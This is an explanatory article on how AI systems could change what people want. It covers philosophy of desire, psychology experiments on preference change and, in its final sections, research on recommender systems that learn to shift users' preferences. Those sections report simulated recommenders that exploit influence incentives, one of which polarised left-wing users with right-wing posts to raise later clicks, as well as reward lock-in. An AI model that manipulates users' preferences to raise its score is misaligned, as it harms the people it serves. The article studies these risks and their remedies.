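# How AI systems could change what people want, and why this is harder to detect than misinformation

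## What is the difference between changing a belief and changing a preference?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can influence people by changing what they believe or what they want. These systems include chatbots, writing assistants that suggest words while a person types, and recommender systems (software that selects and orders the posts, videos or products a person sees). A chatbot that gives the wrong date for an election changes a belief. Misinformation, meaning false or misleading claims, works this way. A video feed that turns a casual jogger into someone who longs to run marathons may have changed a want, even if every statement in the videos was true. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) criticize most research on fitting AI systems to human preferences for treating those preferences as fixed, when the systems themselves help to shape what people attend to, value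 and come to want. Testing that claim requires clearly distinguishing beliefs from wants.

A belief represents how the world is and can be true or false. A desire is a state of wanting something to be so, and philosophers disagree about what that consists in. Someone who wants tea will typically make some, enjoy the thought of it and keep thinking about it. Rival theories treat different effects as the essential one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. On this theory, what people do depends on their beliefs as well as their desires, which is one reason why behaviour alone seldom reveals what a person wants.

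A preference ranks one option or outcome above another by how much a person wants it. Economists who follow "revealed preference" theory treat preferences as nothing more than patterns of choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists instead think a preference is a separate judgement that explains the choice. If a shopping site rearranges its page and a customer clicks on a different product, the customer's preference has changed under the revealed-preference view, but under the other view the customer may simply have clicked on whatever was at the top.

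A value is a general and relatively stable aim, such as security or achievement, that guides preferences across situations. Kanwal and Tran treat values as the most abstract of several layers, which also include short-term wants, practical goals and the commitments that make up a person's identity. Two people can share values but differ in their value priorities, the relative weight each gives to those values in a particular judgment. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of a specific thing, and it usually mixes beliefs with preferences. Someone's attitude to nuclear power may combine a belief about how often reactors fail with a preference for cheap electricity over other goods, so if the attitude becomes more favourable, either the belief or the preference may have changed.

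### Direction of fit

Philosophers usually distinguish beliefs from desires by their "direction of fit", meaning which should change when the state of mind and the world disagree. In 1957 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's purchases don't match his list, the mistake is in what he did, but if they don't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. A belief is like the record because it should change to match the world, while a desire is like the shopping list because the person who has it tries to make the world match it.

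In 1994, the philosopher Michael Smith tried to replace the metaphor with a description of how beliefs and desires behave. When something appears not to be so, a person tends to lose the belief that it is so, but a desire that it be so tends to last and disposes the person to bring it about. For example, someone who believes it is warm outside stops believing it after stepping into cold air, while someone who wants to be warm goes on wanting it and fetches a coat.

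*Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) gives counterexamples to Smith's account for both beliefs and desires. Fred is sure that it will not rain, and he remains sure even though he admits that the black clouds look like rain. Sue roots for an American football team only while it is winning, so her desire for its victory disappears when she sees it losing, much as Smith expected a belief to do. Sobel and Copp's deeper objection is that Smith's account is circular. Something has to bring the contrary fact to the person's mind. If it is a belief, Smith has used the notion he set out to explain. If it is only an appearance, the person can dismiss it, as an experienced driver dismisses the apparent puddles on a hot, dry road.

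These objections count against using direction of fit to define belief and desire, and philosophers have not agreed on how to fix the definition. The objections are much weaker against the claim that beliefs and desires are judged by different standards. Sobel and Copp themselves accept that a belief's rationality depends on norms about evidence, while a desire's depends on norms of practical reason.

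### A worked example

Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, represents a person's beliefs as probabilities and their desires as utilities, which are numbers for how much they want each outcome. It combines the two in an option's expected utility, which is the probability of each possible outcome multiplied by its utility, then added together.

Suppose that a person is considering a job in another city. Staying put is worth 3. The person thinks that the move has a 0.6 chance of success, which would be worth 10, and a 0.4 chance of failure, which would be worth minus 10. The expected utility of moving is then

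0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 6 − 4 = 2,

and since 2 is less than 3, the person stays.

Suppose the person now hears that the employer keeps most of its recruits, and raises their estimate of the probability of success to 0.7. Moving scores 7 − 3 = 4, and the person goes. Suppose instead that the probability stays at 0.6, but the person comes to care more about this kind of career, so that success is worth 12. Moving scores 7.2 − 4 = 3.2, and the person also goes. The first is a change of belief and the second a change of preference, but an observer who sees only the move can't tell which one happened.

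These utilities can be understood through choices between gambles, which Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed as a way to measure strength of preference. On the original scale, giving staying a value of 3 means being indifferent between staying and a gamble with a 65 per cent chance of success, because 0.65 × 10 − 0.35 × 10 = 3. This person therefore requires a 65 per cent chance of success before moving, but estimates the chance at only 60. The change of belief raises that estimate to 70 per cent. The change of preference leaves the estimate at 60 but raises the value of success to 12, which lowers the required chance to about 59 per cent.

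An observer who could offer the person many gambles might recover both the probabilities and the utilities behind their choices. But in Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, even a consistent set of preferences can fit several different assignments of probability and utility. Separating the two in real data takes more than a record of choices.

### Wanting a thing for itself or for what it brings

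Both versions of the story end with someone who would rather move than stay, and in everyday speech both are changes of preference, but they change different kinds of preference. An intrinsic preference is for something a person wants for itself, while an instrumental preference is for something they want because they believe it leads to something else. Dietrich and List (2010) draw a similar distinction in *Where do preferences come from?* when they describe standard rational choice theory. In that theory, people change only their "derived" preferences over actions, as they learn what those actions are likely to bring, and never their "fundamental" preferences over fully specified outcomes.

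A person forms an instrumental preference by concluding that one thing would make another thing they already want more likely. The new want is stronger the more they want the original thing and the more useful the means seems, so correcting a fact can change it. For example, if someone wants to move for a job because an advertisement overstated the salary, learning the true figure may end their wish to move but leave their wish for money as strong as before. An AI system that misquoted the salary would have shifted an instrumental preference through a false belief, and an accurate source could shift it back.

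Someone who simply wants to live by the sea can't be corrected in this way. David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher behind much of this framework, held that a passion is unreasonable only when it comes with a false judgement. In practice, the two kinds of wanting mix. A father may want his daughter to do well both for her own sake and because he would lose sleep otherwise. Curing his insomnia would remove only the second reason.

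### Attention as a third route

Influence can also alter a person's choice by changing which features of the options they consider, even if the probability of success and the value placed on it stay the same. In Dietrich and List's model, a person ranks options only by their "motivationally salient" properties, the ones they focus on when forming the preference. The ranking depends on a more stable "weighing relation", which determines how the person would rank any combination of properties if those properties were salient.

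Their example uses four cakes: one sweet and healthy, one only healthy, one only sweet, and one neither. The person's weighing relation ranks these combinations of properties in that order. It produces four different rankings of the cakes, depending on which properties are salient to the person.

| What the person attends to | How the person ranks the cakes |
|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | Sweet and healthy; then healthy only; then sweet only; then neither |
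| Sweetness alone | The two sweet cakes tie, above the other two |
| Health alone | The two healthy cakes tie, above the other two |
| Neither | All four tie |

A person is choosing between a healthy cake that is not sweet and a sweet cake that is not healthy. When they consider both properties, they prefer the healthy cake. When only sweetness stands out to them, they prefer the sweet one, even though they still weigh health against sweetness in the same way and may still know which cake is healthy.

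Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, prove that under some plausible conditions such preferences take an additive form. The utility of an option *x* is

*u*(*x*) = sum of *v*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) over the salient dimensions *j* only,

where *v*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) is the value that the person gives to the option's position on dimension *j*. The job example fits this form. Let the 3 for staying consist of 5 for living near family and minus 2 for dull work, and let living away from family count for zero. If family drops out of the person's attention, staying falls to minus 2. Moving still scores 2, and the person goes.

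An economist might answer that such a person has learned something, so only their beliefs have changed. Dietrich and List think this explains some cases but not others. A voter may always have known that parties differ on religion and only later begin to care. Salience can also fade, whereas acquired information does not in the standard model. Someone who grows rich, for example, may stop caring how policies affect the poor while remembering every fact about poverty. And a man fighting an alcohol addiction may refuse to enter a bar because he predicts that the wine will tempt him once he is inside. This precaution makes little sense if his preferences are stable and only his information can change. Their example of a businessman who survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity is less clear, since he may well have learned how suddenly a life can end. They claim only that this lesson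 is not the whole explanation.

Because a preference is a ranking, a shift of attention that changes the ranking counts as a change of preference. The change may be shallow, since the old ranking can return as soon as the person notices the neglected feature again. Another theory of desire, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to T. M. Scanlon, links desire and attention more closely. It holds that to desire something, in one sense, is to have one's attention drawn insistently to the considerations in its favour. Attention is especially relevant to AI influence because recommender systems are built to select and order what people see.

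### Is wanting a kind of believing?

Hume took belief and desire to be separate states, with no necessary connection between them. Some of his opponents hold that a judgement about what is good can move a person without any desire. *Desire as belief* (Lewis, 1999; first published 1988) illustrates their view with a hiring decision. A department must choose between Neiss, an affable old friend of one of the voters, and Meane, who is disagreeable but slightly better at philosophy. The voter reluctantly backs Meane, believing that this would be good all things considered. Lewis, who sided with Hume, replied that the voter does have a desire to hire the best candidate. He called it a "cold" desire, one without enthusiasm or pleasure, and said that cold desires can move people too.

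Lewis then attacked a precise version of the opposing view, the "desire-as-belief" thesis, which holds that a rational person desires something exactly as strongly as they believe it to be good. *Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List, 2009) gives a short version of the argument. Let A be the proposition that one moves to the new city, and G the proposition that moving is good. The thesis sets the desire for A equal to the probability of G. Lewis adds the seemingly harmless requirement that learning A is true should not change how much one desires A. Together, the thesis and this requirement imply that the probability of G given A must always equal the probability of G.

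Ordinary learning breaks that equality. Suppose a person treats A and G as unrelated and gives each a probability of one half, so each of the four combinations has a probability of one quarter. The person then learns that A and G are not both true. The three remaining combinations then have a probability of one third each. The probability of G is now one third, but the probability of G given A is zero, and the strength of the desire to move cannot equal both.

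Several replies challenge the requirement. Bradley and List argue that it loses its appeal in exactly the cases that cause the trouble. If a person has evidence linking the move to its being a bad idea, learning that the move will happen should change how they regard it. Bradley and Stefánsson's *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) goes further, arguing that the requirement is inconsistent with the standard form of the decision theory Lewis assumed. Others revise the thesis. Broome's *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991) proposes that desire should match expected goodness, which is the degrees of goodness a thing might have, weighted by their probabilities. Both Humeans and their opponents can accept this. Hájek and Pettit's *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004) lets the content of "A is good" depend partly on the person's own state of mind, so that it can shift as beliefs shift and the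 proof fails. Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy a victory, because it gives up on objective goodness.

Byrne and Hájek strengthened Lewis's result in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997), but they thought an opponent of Hume might still escape it, for instance by holding that it applies only to extremely idealised agents. On balance, Lewis's argument counts against one strict equation between desire and belief only when that equation is combined with a requirement his critics have good grounds to reject, so it remains open whether wanting is a kind of believing.

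Whether desires are beliefs about the good matters less for AI influence than one might expect. If they are, raising the value a person places on success from 10 to 12 also changes a belief, the one about how good success would be. That change still differs from raising the probability of success from 0.6 to 0.7, because an employer's records are direct evidence about the chance of success, but no record settles how much success should matter to the person deciding.

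### Preference change, persuasion and manipulation

Preference change is a result, in which a person ranks outcomes differently from before. Persuasion is influence that works by offering reasons, and it can change beliefs, preferences or both. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgment, though accounts differ on exactly what counts as manipulation.

Shifting someone's attention can be a way of reasoning with them or of manipulating them. A friend who reminds the job-seeker about family is offering a reason. The political scientist William Riker studied the manipulative kind under the name "heresthetics", which Dietrich and List describe as the art of political manipulation by leading voters to see policies along different dimensions. A politician can do this without saying anything false.

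## How can contact with an AI system change what a person wants?

Psychologists know several ways to change what people like without telling them anything false, and they discovered most of them long before recommender systems existed. Each depends on something an AI system can control, such as which options a person sees or how often they see them. But the evidence is uneven, and several famous effects shrank or disappeared when researchers repeated the experiments with better designs.

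### Repeated exposure

Zajonc (1965), in *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, proposed that repeated exposure to something is enough to make people like it more. He showed students invented words up to 25 times and had them say each one aloud. He then told them the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess whether each meant something good or bad. Students guessed more positive meanings for the words they had seen more often. The same happened with Chinese characters, which they only looked at for about two seconds at a time. In a third experiment, students saw yearbook photographs of men and rated how much they might like each man. Nine of the 12 faces got higher ratings when students had seen them more often.

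Only the experiment with faces measured liking. A student who guesses that a Turkish word means something good has formed a belief about the word. Zajonc expected that asking students directly how much they liked the words would have given the same result, but he switched to faces because they left less room for guesses about meaning.

The result for faces is now in doubt. *Absence of a Mere-Exposure Effect in Older and Younger Adults* (Chow, Rhodes and colleagues, 2022) reports four online experiments, each of which showed more than 90 people neutral faces up to seven times. Repetition did not increase liking in either age group, and in every experiment the data were at least 16 times more probable if repetition had no effect than if it had one. Participants did prefer younger faces, so the method could detect a difference in liking. Chow and colleagues suggest faces may be a special case,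 because people may be reluctant to call one stranger more likable than another for no reason.

Exposure also has limits with other materials. According to *Headlines win elections*, the effect is reliable at about 10 showings, but for some kinds of material it can reverse at 30 or more. In *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015) found that repetition made neutral and mildly pleasant smells more pleasant, but not unpleasant or very pleasant ones. In Zajonc's data, ratings rose with the logarithm of the number of showings, so ten more encounters with a word someone has already seen a thousand times should hardly matter. A feed determines how often its users encounter a song, a face or a slogan. These results suggest that it has the most influence on how much they like things that are new to them and that they don't yet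 feel strongly about.

### Pairing with pleasant things

A feed also determines which things appear next to each other. Repeatedly pairing a thing with something pleasant or unpleasant can change how people feel about it, an effect psychologists call "evaluative conditioning". In the 1950s, Staats and Staats, in *Attitudes Established by Classical Conditioning*, showed students the words "Dutch" and "Swedish" 18 times each while reading other words aloud. One group heard pleasant words, such as "gift" and "happy", with "Dutch" and unpleasant words, such as "bitter" and "failure", with "Swedish". The other group heard the reverse. On a seven-point scale, students rated a nationality about 0.8 of a point more pleasant when it had been paired with pleasant words than when it had been paired with unpleasant ones.

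That analysis covered only 24 people, after Staats and Staats excluded students who had noticed the pairings. They also cautioned that they had changed responses to a name but had not shown any change in behaviour towards Dutch people. Critics later suspected that the students had worked out what the experimenters wanted.

*Evaluative conditioning interventions* (2025) combined 505 results from 23,845 participants in studies that used pairing to change attitudes or behaviour. The average effect was 0.21 standard deviations, measured with a version of the effect size *d*. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who went through the pairing would score higher than about 58 per cent of those who did not. The effect was smaller when researchers measured it after a delay, and there were some signs that positive results were more likely to be published.

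The evidence that pairing works on people who don't notice it is weak. *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task* repeated a well-known experiment of this kind with 1,478 adults. The researchers found a small effect when they used the original test to exclude people who had noticed the pairings, but no effect when they used three other tests. Heycke, Aust and Stahl (2017), in *Subliminal influence on preferences?*, found an effect when people saw a picture for a full second but not when it appeared very briefly. Exposure may have the same limit, since de Zilva, Vu and colleagues (2013), in *Exposure Is Not Enough*, found that repetition increased liking only for images that people had consciously seen. But people can notice a pairing without knowing that it has influenced them. For example, someone can notice that a brand always appears beside funny videos without realising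 that this is why they like it.

A chatbot could also pair things, for example by describing one option more warmly than another. It is still unclear how much pairing matters in everyday life, and *Evaluative Conditioning* (Moran, Nudler and Bar-Anan, 2023) lists this among the field's most important open questions.

### Reward and habit

Companion apps, which are chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner, can reward every return visit with warmth and attention. People tend to repeat what brings them rewards, but repeating something doesn't show that they have come to want it more. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes a test that animal researchers use to tell the two apart.

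In one kind of experiment, researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets. They then make the pellets unappealing, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it feel sick after eating them. When returned to the lever, a moderately trained rat presses less than it would for food it still wants, but an extensively trained rat keeps pressing. Its pressing has become a habit, which differs from a new preference because the surroundings trigger it whether or not the rat wants the food.

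Researchers have struggled to produce the same shift in people. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had practised pressing keys for snacks over three days kept pressing even after eating their fill, while people with one day of practice cut back. De Wit and colleagues then tried five times to create habits through extra training, twice with a version of Tricomi's task, and failed each time. Two other teams also failed to reproduce the result. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) tested 107 students with money instead of snacks, making an outcome that had earned money lose it instead. Extra training again made no difference. When they reanalysed earlier data, people were more likely to keep pressing if eating the snack had reduced their desire for it less. Many of these people, who had seemed to be acting out of habit,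 may still have wanted the food.

Habits are easier to detect when people have to respond quickly, which may matter for fast scrolling. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* fitted a model from animal research to the posts of 2,696 users of Twitter (now X). A mixture of reward learning and habit explained their posting, and frequent posters showed more signs of habit. If that is right, time spent on an app is a poor measure of how much someone wants to be there.

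### Liking what one has chosen

Acting on a preference can also change it. In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm asked people to rate several items, choose between two they had rated about equally, and rate everything again. The second time, they rated the chosen item higher and the rejected one lower. The usual explanation was that people feel discomfort, called "cognitive dissonance", when their actions and preferences conflict, and can relieve it by changing the preference.

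More than 50 years later, Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that the same pattern would appear even if choosing changed nothing, because ratings are imprecise. Suppose someone's true liking for two albums is 6.5 and 7.5 out of 10, but one day they rate both at 7. If asked to choose, they will probably pick the second album. If they then rate both again, the scores will on average be 6.5 and 7.5. The chosen album seems to have gained half a point and the rejected one to have lost half a point, although the person's tastes have not changed. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated 10,000 experiments in which preferences never changed and got the classic result. They also reproduced the finding that easy choices have less effect, which researchers had taken as support for dissonance.

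Later researchers found ways around the problem. Some added a condition in which people rate the items twice before choosing. Choosing can't have caused any apparent change between those two ratings, so researchers can subtract that change from the one found in the usual design. Sharot and colleagues instead had people make a blind choice. Participants thought they were choosing between holiday destinations that flashed up for two milliseconds, but the screen showed only strings of nonsense letters. They still came to prefer the destinations they believed they had picked, while a random choice by a computer had no such effect.

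Izuma and Murayama combined four sets of results from studies with these corrections and found an effect of *d* = 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of the traditional experiments. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman later combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found an effect of 0.40 (*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, 2021). Choosing does seem to change what people like, but by less than the older experiments suggested.

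Any app that keeps asking people to choose could have this effect. Chen and Risen's objection also applies to the data these apps collect. If someone clicks on a cooking video and then watches many more, the first click may have helped create an interest in cooking, or it may just have revealed an existing one.

### Learning one's views from one's own words

The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people partly work out their own attitudes by observing what they say and do, as an outsider would. He used this idea to reinterpret a 1959 experiment in which Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a boring task was enjoyable. Those paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. Festinger attributed this to dissonance, since $1 was too little to justify lying. Bem argued that anyone who praises a task for just $1 looks like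 someone who enjoyed it, and that the students drew the same conclusion about themselves. When he described the situation to outsiders, they predicted the same pattern of ratings.

Both processes may play a part. In the research that Kanwal and Tran survey, choices change preferences most often when the initial preference is weak or uncertain. That fits Bem's account, because someone with no clear preference has more reason to infer one from their own behaviour.

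Writing assistants could affect people in this way. A user who accepts a suggested sentence is making a statement in their own name that software wrote, and they may later treat it as evidence of what they think. But they could also discount it if they remember that the assistant supplied the words, just as the students who received $20 could attribute what they said to the money. Bem's theory doesn't predict which will happen, so experiments with the assistants themselves matter.

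### Preferences that form during questioning

Sometimes a person has no settled preference until someone asks for one. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed this in 1971 with pairs of bets. One bet might offer an almost certain win of $4, and the other about a 30 per cent chance of winning $16. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, so their two answers don't fit any single ranking. A common explanation is that people focus on the odds when choosing and on the money when setting a price. The result has held up well, and two economists who set out to discredit it in 1979 reproduced it instead.

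Wording can matter as much as the type of question. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the two figures carry the same information.

A chatbot can influence both the question and the considerations that go into the answer. Suppose someone asks it which of two flats to rent. If it begins with commuting times, the person may rank the flats differently than if it begins with natural light. As with Dietrich and List's cakes, only the person's attention may have shifted. The chatbot can then praise the choice. If the person had no ranking beforehand, though, the chatbot is better described as helping to create a preference than as changing one. Such a preference may not last, since a different question the next day could produce a different answer.

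### Adapting to the options on offer

People may also come to want what is available and stop wanting what is not. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed this using the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Strictly speaking, the fox has changed a belief about the grapes. It would have changed a preference if it still thought they were sweet but no longer cared for sweet things.

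In a more ordinary example from Zajonc, Americans grow a lot of corn because they like it, but they may like it partly because they see so much of it. Many Europeans of the time saw little corn and shuddered at the thought of eating it. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) proposes a general model of this kind, in which the options around a person affect what they do and want, people tend to prefer activities they find easy, and doing something can lead to liking it.

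A video feed could have this effect by showing someone short clips until they lose interest in long films. This route has the least experimental support. Franklin and colleagues offer a framework but don't test it. Controlled experiments are also hard to run on the options people live with for years, and outside the laboratory those options vary along with income, upbringing and much else.

### What AI adds to advertising and peer influence

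Advertisers have long repeated messages to huge audiences, but traditional advertising shows everyone much the same message. Friends tailor what they say and adjust it to one another's reactions, but each person has only a few friends. An AI system can repeat messages to a huge audience while tailoring them to each person and adjusting them as that person reacts. Franklin and colleagues describe how commercial recommender systems use people's past behaviour, and that of similar users, to choose content that will make them click, buy or stay longer.

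It is well established that AI systems can do these things. The classic psychological experiments can't show how much the combination adds, because none of them used AI and they typically followed a fixed procedure.

**Personalisation** might help a system find things a user feels neutral about, which is where exposure seems to work best. It is an open question whether people differ consistently enough for this to matter.

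**Repetition** is a limited way to change what a person wants, because the effect of exposure levels off and can reverse. An AI companion that says something new each day might avoid this problem, but that is conjecture.

A feed can adjust while it runs, dropping what fails and showing more of what works. This is its clearest difference from the laboratory, where Staats and Staats fixed their 18 pairings in advance. Franklin and colleagues warn of a runaway loop in which recommendations change what people like, and those new preferences then guide the next recommendations. Their argument is theoretical, and whether a system would learn to exploit such a loop depends on how its developers train it.

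**Scale** means that even a small effect could change the average in a large population, but only if it pushes most people in the same direction. A personalised system might push different people in different directions. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment in which simple bots encouraged particular pairs of people in a network to cooperate, and cooperation rose across the group. Their behaviour changed, but people may have cooperated more because they expected others to, without caring more about cooperation.

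## Why might an AI system learn to change preferences when nobody asked it to?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a recommender system can learn to change its users' preferences even when its developers only want it to satisfy them. A social media feed can get more clicks by learning what each person likes, but also by changing what they like. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) quotes Russell's warning that such a system "changes you in a way that makes you more predictable", because it can then send you things you are sure to click on. People with more extreme preferences are especially predictable, according to Russell's account as reported in the New Statesman.

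In reinforcement learning, developers write a reward function, such as a count of clicks, and the software tries out actions and gradually favours those that lead to a higher total. Suppose a person with mild and varied interests clicks on 3 in every 10 posts, while a devoted fan of one football club clicks on 6 in every 10 posts about it. If the software happened to turn the first person into the second, it would get twice as many clicks, and training would reinforce the actions that caused the change. This can happen without a plan or any concept of a preference, as long as some early posts lead to more clicks later.

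A system has an influence incentive when it scores best by changing the person whose responses determine its score. According to *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, a feed can have this incentive only if its content affects the user's opinions and the changed opinions affect its score. Many feeds that count clicks probably meet both conditions, but that shows only that influence could raise their scores. A feed might show extreme posts simply because people click on them straight away, and it would then show the same posts even if nobody's views shifted.

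Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, propose a way to tell whether a system has learned to use its influence over what users want. They compare its recommendations with those the same training would have produced if recommendations never affected what users later wanted. If the two differ, the system has learned to use its influence, which they call exploiting "user tampering"; otherwise, any change in the users is a by-product. Researchers can make this comparison in a simulation but not on a real platform, where they can't remove the effect of recommendations on users.

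### A model in which the person can change

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and one fixed reward function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) replaces the fixed function with a family of functions, one for each "cognitive state" *θ* the person could be in. An action can change the person's state as well as the outside world, so an action that scores badly today may score well tomorrow.

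A feed that counts clicks takes each score from the person as they are at that moment. Over *n* steps it therefore maximises

*R*(*a*₁; *θ*₁) + *R*(*a*₂; *θ*₂) + … + *R*(*a*ₙ; *θ*ₙ),

where *a*₁ is the system's action at the first step, *θ*₁ is the person's state at that step, and so on.

In the main example, a man called Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. At each step, the system can either show him some or not. The system scores minus 100 the first time it shows them, because Bob still dislikes them, but seeing them also turns him into a conspiracy theorist. The system scores plus 100 each time it shows them after that.

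| Showing | Bob's state at the time | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Original | −100 | −100 |
| Second | Converted | +100 | 0 |
| Third | Converted | +100 | +100 |

If leaving Bob alone scores zero, converting him scores worse after one showing, the same after two and better from the third onwards. The total score for converting him is 100 × (*n* − 2) after *n* showings, so it keeps growing for as long as the system runs.

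Bob's original preferences would give the three showings a total of minus 300, and his new preferences would give them plus 300. Most people will probably side with the original Bob, but the totals alone don't show that he is right. The same numbers would describe good teaching if the system were offering piano lessons to a child who hated them at first and later loved them. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that the influence can look desirable in a different story with the same mathematics.

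The example also mixes belief with preference. In this model, a cognitive state includes beliefs and emotions, and a man who becomes a conspiracy theorist has presumably changed his mind about some facts. He may want the videos only because he now thinks they are true, which would make his new preference instrumental. The system's score is the same either way, so an influence incentive can lead it to change beliefs, preferences or both.

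In this model, a system influences someone if the person's reward function develops differently than it would have if the system had taken no action. An influence incentive exists when every best-scoring strategy has this effect. This standard is looser than Kasirzadeh and Evans's test because it also counts changes that add nothing to the score.

### Long and short horizons

Converting Bob is worthwhile for the system only if it counts at least three steps. The number of steps it counts is called its horizon. Carroll and colleagues consider a person with two possible reward functions and an action that permanently switches the person from one to the other. They prove that if the system can earn a higher long-run average score per step after the switch than it ever could without it, then every best strategy makes the switch when the horizon is long enough.

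The reason is that the system loses points only once, when it makes the switch, but gains points at every later step. Even if the switch loses 1,000 points and gains only one per step, the total gain exceeds the loss after a little over 1,000 steps. A feed that shows someone 40 posts a day would reach that point in less than a month. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, who returns to his old self whenever the system leaves him alone, and real people fit its assumptions even less well. But it does show that a large initial loss isn't enough by itself to keep a system from changing someone.

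An obvious remedy is to shorten the horizon, so that the system considers only the next click. This rules out influence that takes several steps to achieve or to be rewarded. But it doesn't rule out influence that is rewarded immediately, and the system ignores any harm that comes later. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click now, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations and less likely to engage with later ones. A system with a horizon of one step chooses clickbait every time, while a system with a longer horizon avoids it because the later losses count. This was one reason why YouTube explored longer horizons. Clickbait mainly changes the user's belief about how far to trust the recommendations, but a system with a short horizon could also change preferences without taking the later effects into account.

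### Locking in the original preferences

Another remedy is to judge everything by the person's initial preferences. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* suggests rewarding a feed for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of the clicks it receives. Changing the user's opinions would then bring no extra reward, provided the predictions leave out the effects of that change.

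But people also change for reasons of their own. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of someone who becomes interested in politics independently of the feed. A system that relied on an outdated model of this person would keep showing them very little about politics.

Carroll and colleagues describe a worse version, which they call "reward lock-in". If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, its best strategy is to keep him one. If he later happens to return to his old outlook, its best strategy is to convert him again, against his current wishes. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a man called Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Updating the system's model of the person might not help, because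 someone who is locked in may say they want to stay as they are.

An AI system can change someone's preferences even by serving the ones they started with. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to pursue it, but once he is a poet he hates the life and scores it at minus 10 per step. Carroll and colleagues find flaws in all eight of the objectives they compare, including serving a person's original preferences.

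### Simulated recommender systems

An incentive to change preferences matters only if training produces a system that acts on it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, using simulated users whose tastes were points on a circle. The users chose items from lists and gradually moved towards tastes that they expected the feed to satisfy. The researchers made users' choices less random at two places on the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users there.

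Researchers compared a recommender that maximised engagement at the next step with one that maximised it over the long run. They also trained a version of the long-run recommender that was penalised for shifting users' tastes. Each figure in the table is an average over 1,000 simulated users, and higher is better.

| Recommender | Scored by users' tastes at the time | Scored by their original tastes | Scored by the tastes they would have had with random recommendations |
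|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31 per cent more engagement than the short-horizon one, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by the users' original tastes. The short-horizon recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. Adding the penalty cut the long-horizon system's engagement by about 30 per cent and greatly improved its other two scores. That improvement was expected, because the penalty rewarded the system for those scores.

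The preference change is clear here only because the researchers simulated the users and could read their tastes directly. They also deliberately chose a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change preferences. The experiment therefore shows that such a system can find and use an opportunity to shift preferences, but not how often real feeds offer one.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a system that made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A "strong left" user started out clicking on 40 per cent of left-wing posts and 10 per cent of the others. Seeing a right-wing post tended to raise this user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts, up to a limit of 75 per cent, and the reverse applied to right-wing users. The researchers based this rule on evidence that exposure to opposing views can make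 people more polarised. At 40 per cent, 30 left-wing posts would bring about 12 clicks, while at 75 per cent they would bring 22 or 23. The system could therefore get more clicks overall by showing this user some right-wing posts early on, even though the user was less likely to click on them.

The researchers trained the system with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action, and tested it 10,000 times on each of five kinds of user. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session showing centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed what they liked. It then showed mainly right-wing posts, although these got few clicks. In the second half, it showed left-wing posts, which the users now liked more than before. It did the opposite with right-wing users. It mostly showed centrists, whom the simulated posts could not polarise, what they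 already liked. This is good evidence that the system had learned to use its influence, because a system that was only maximising the next click would have had no reason to show left-wing users so many right-wing posts.

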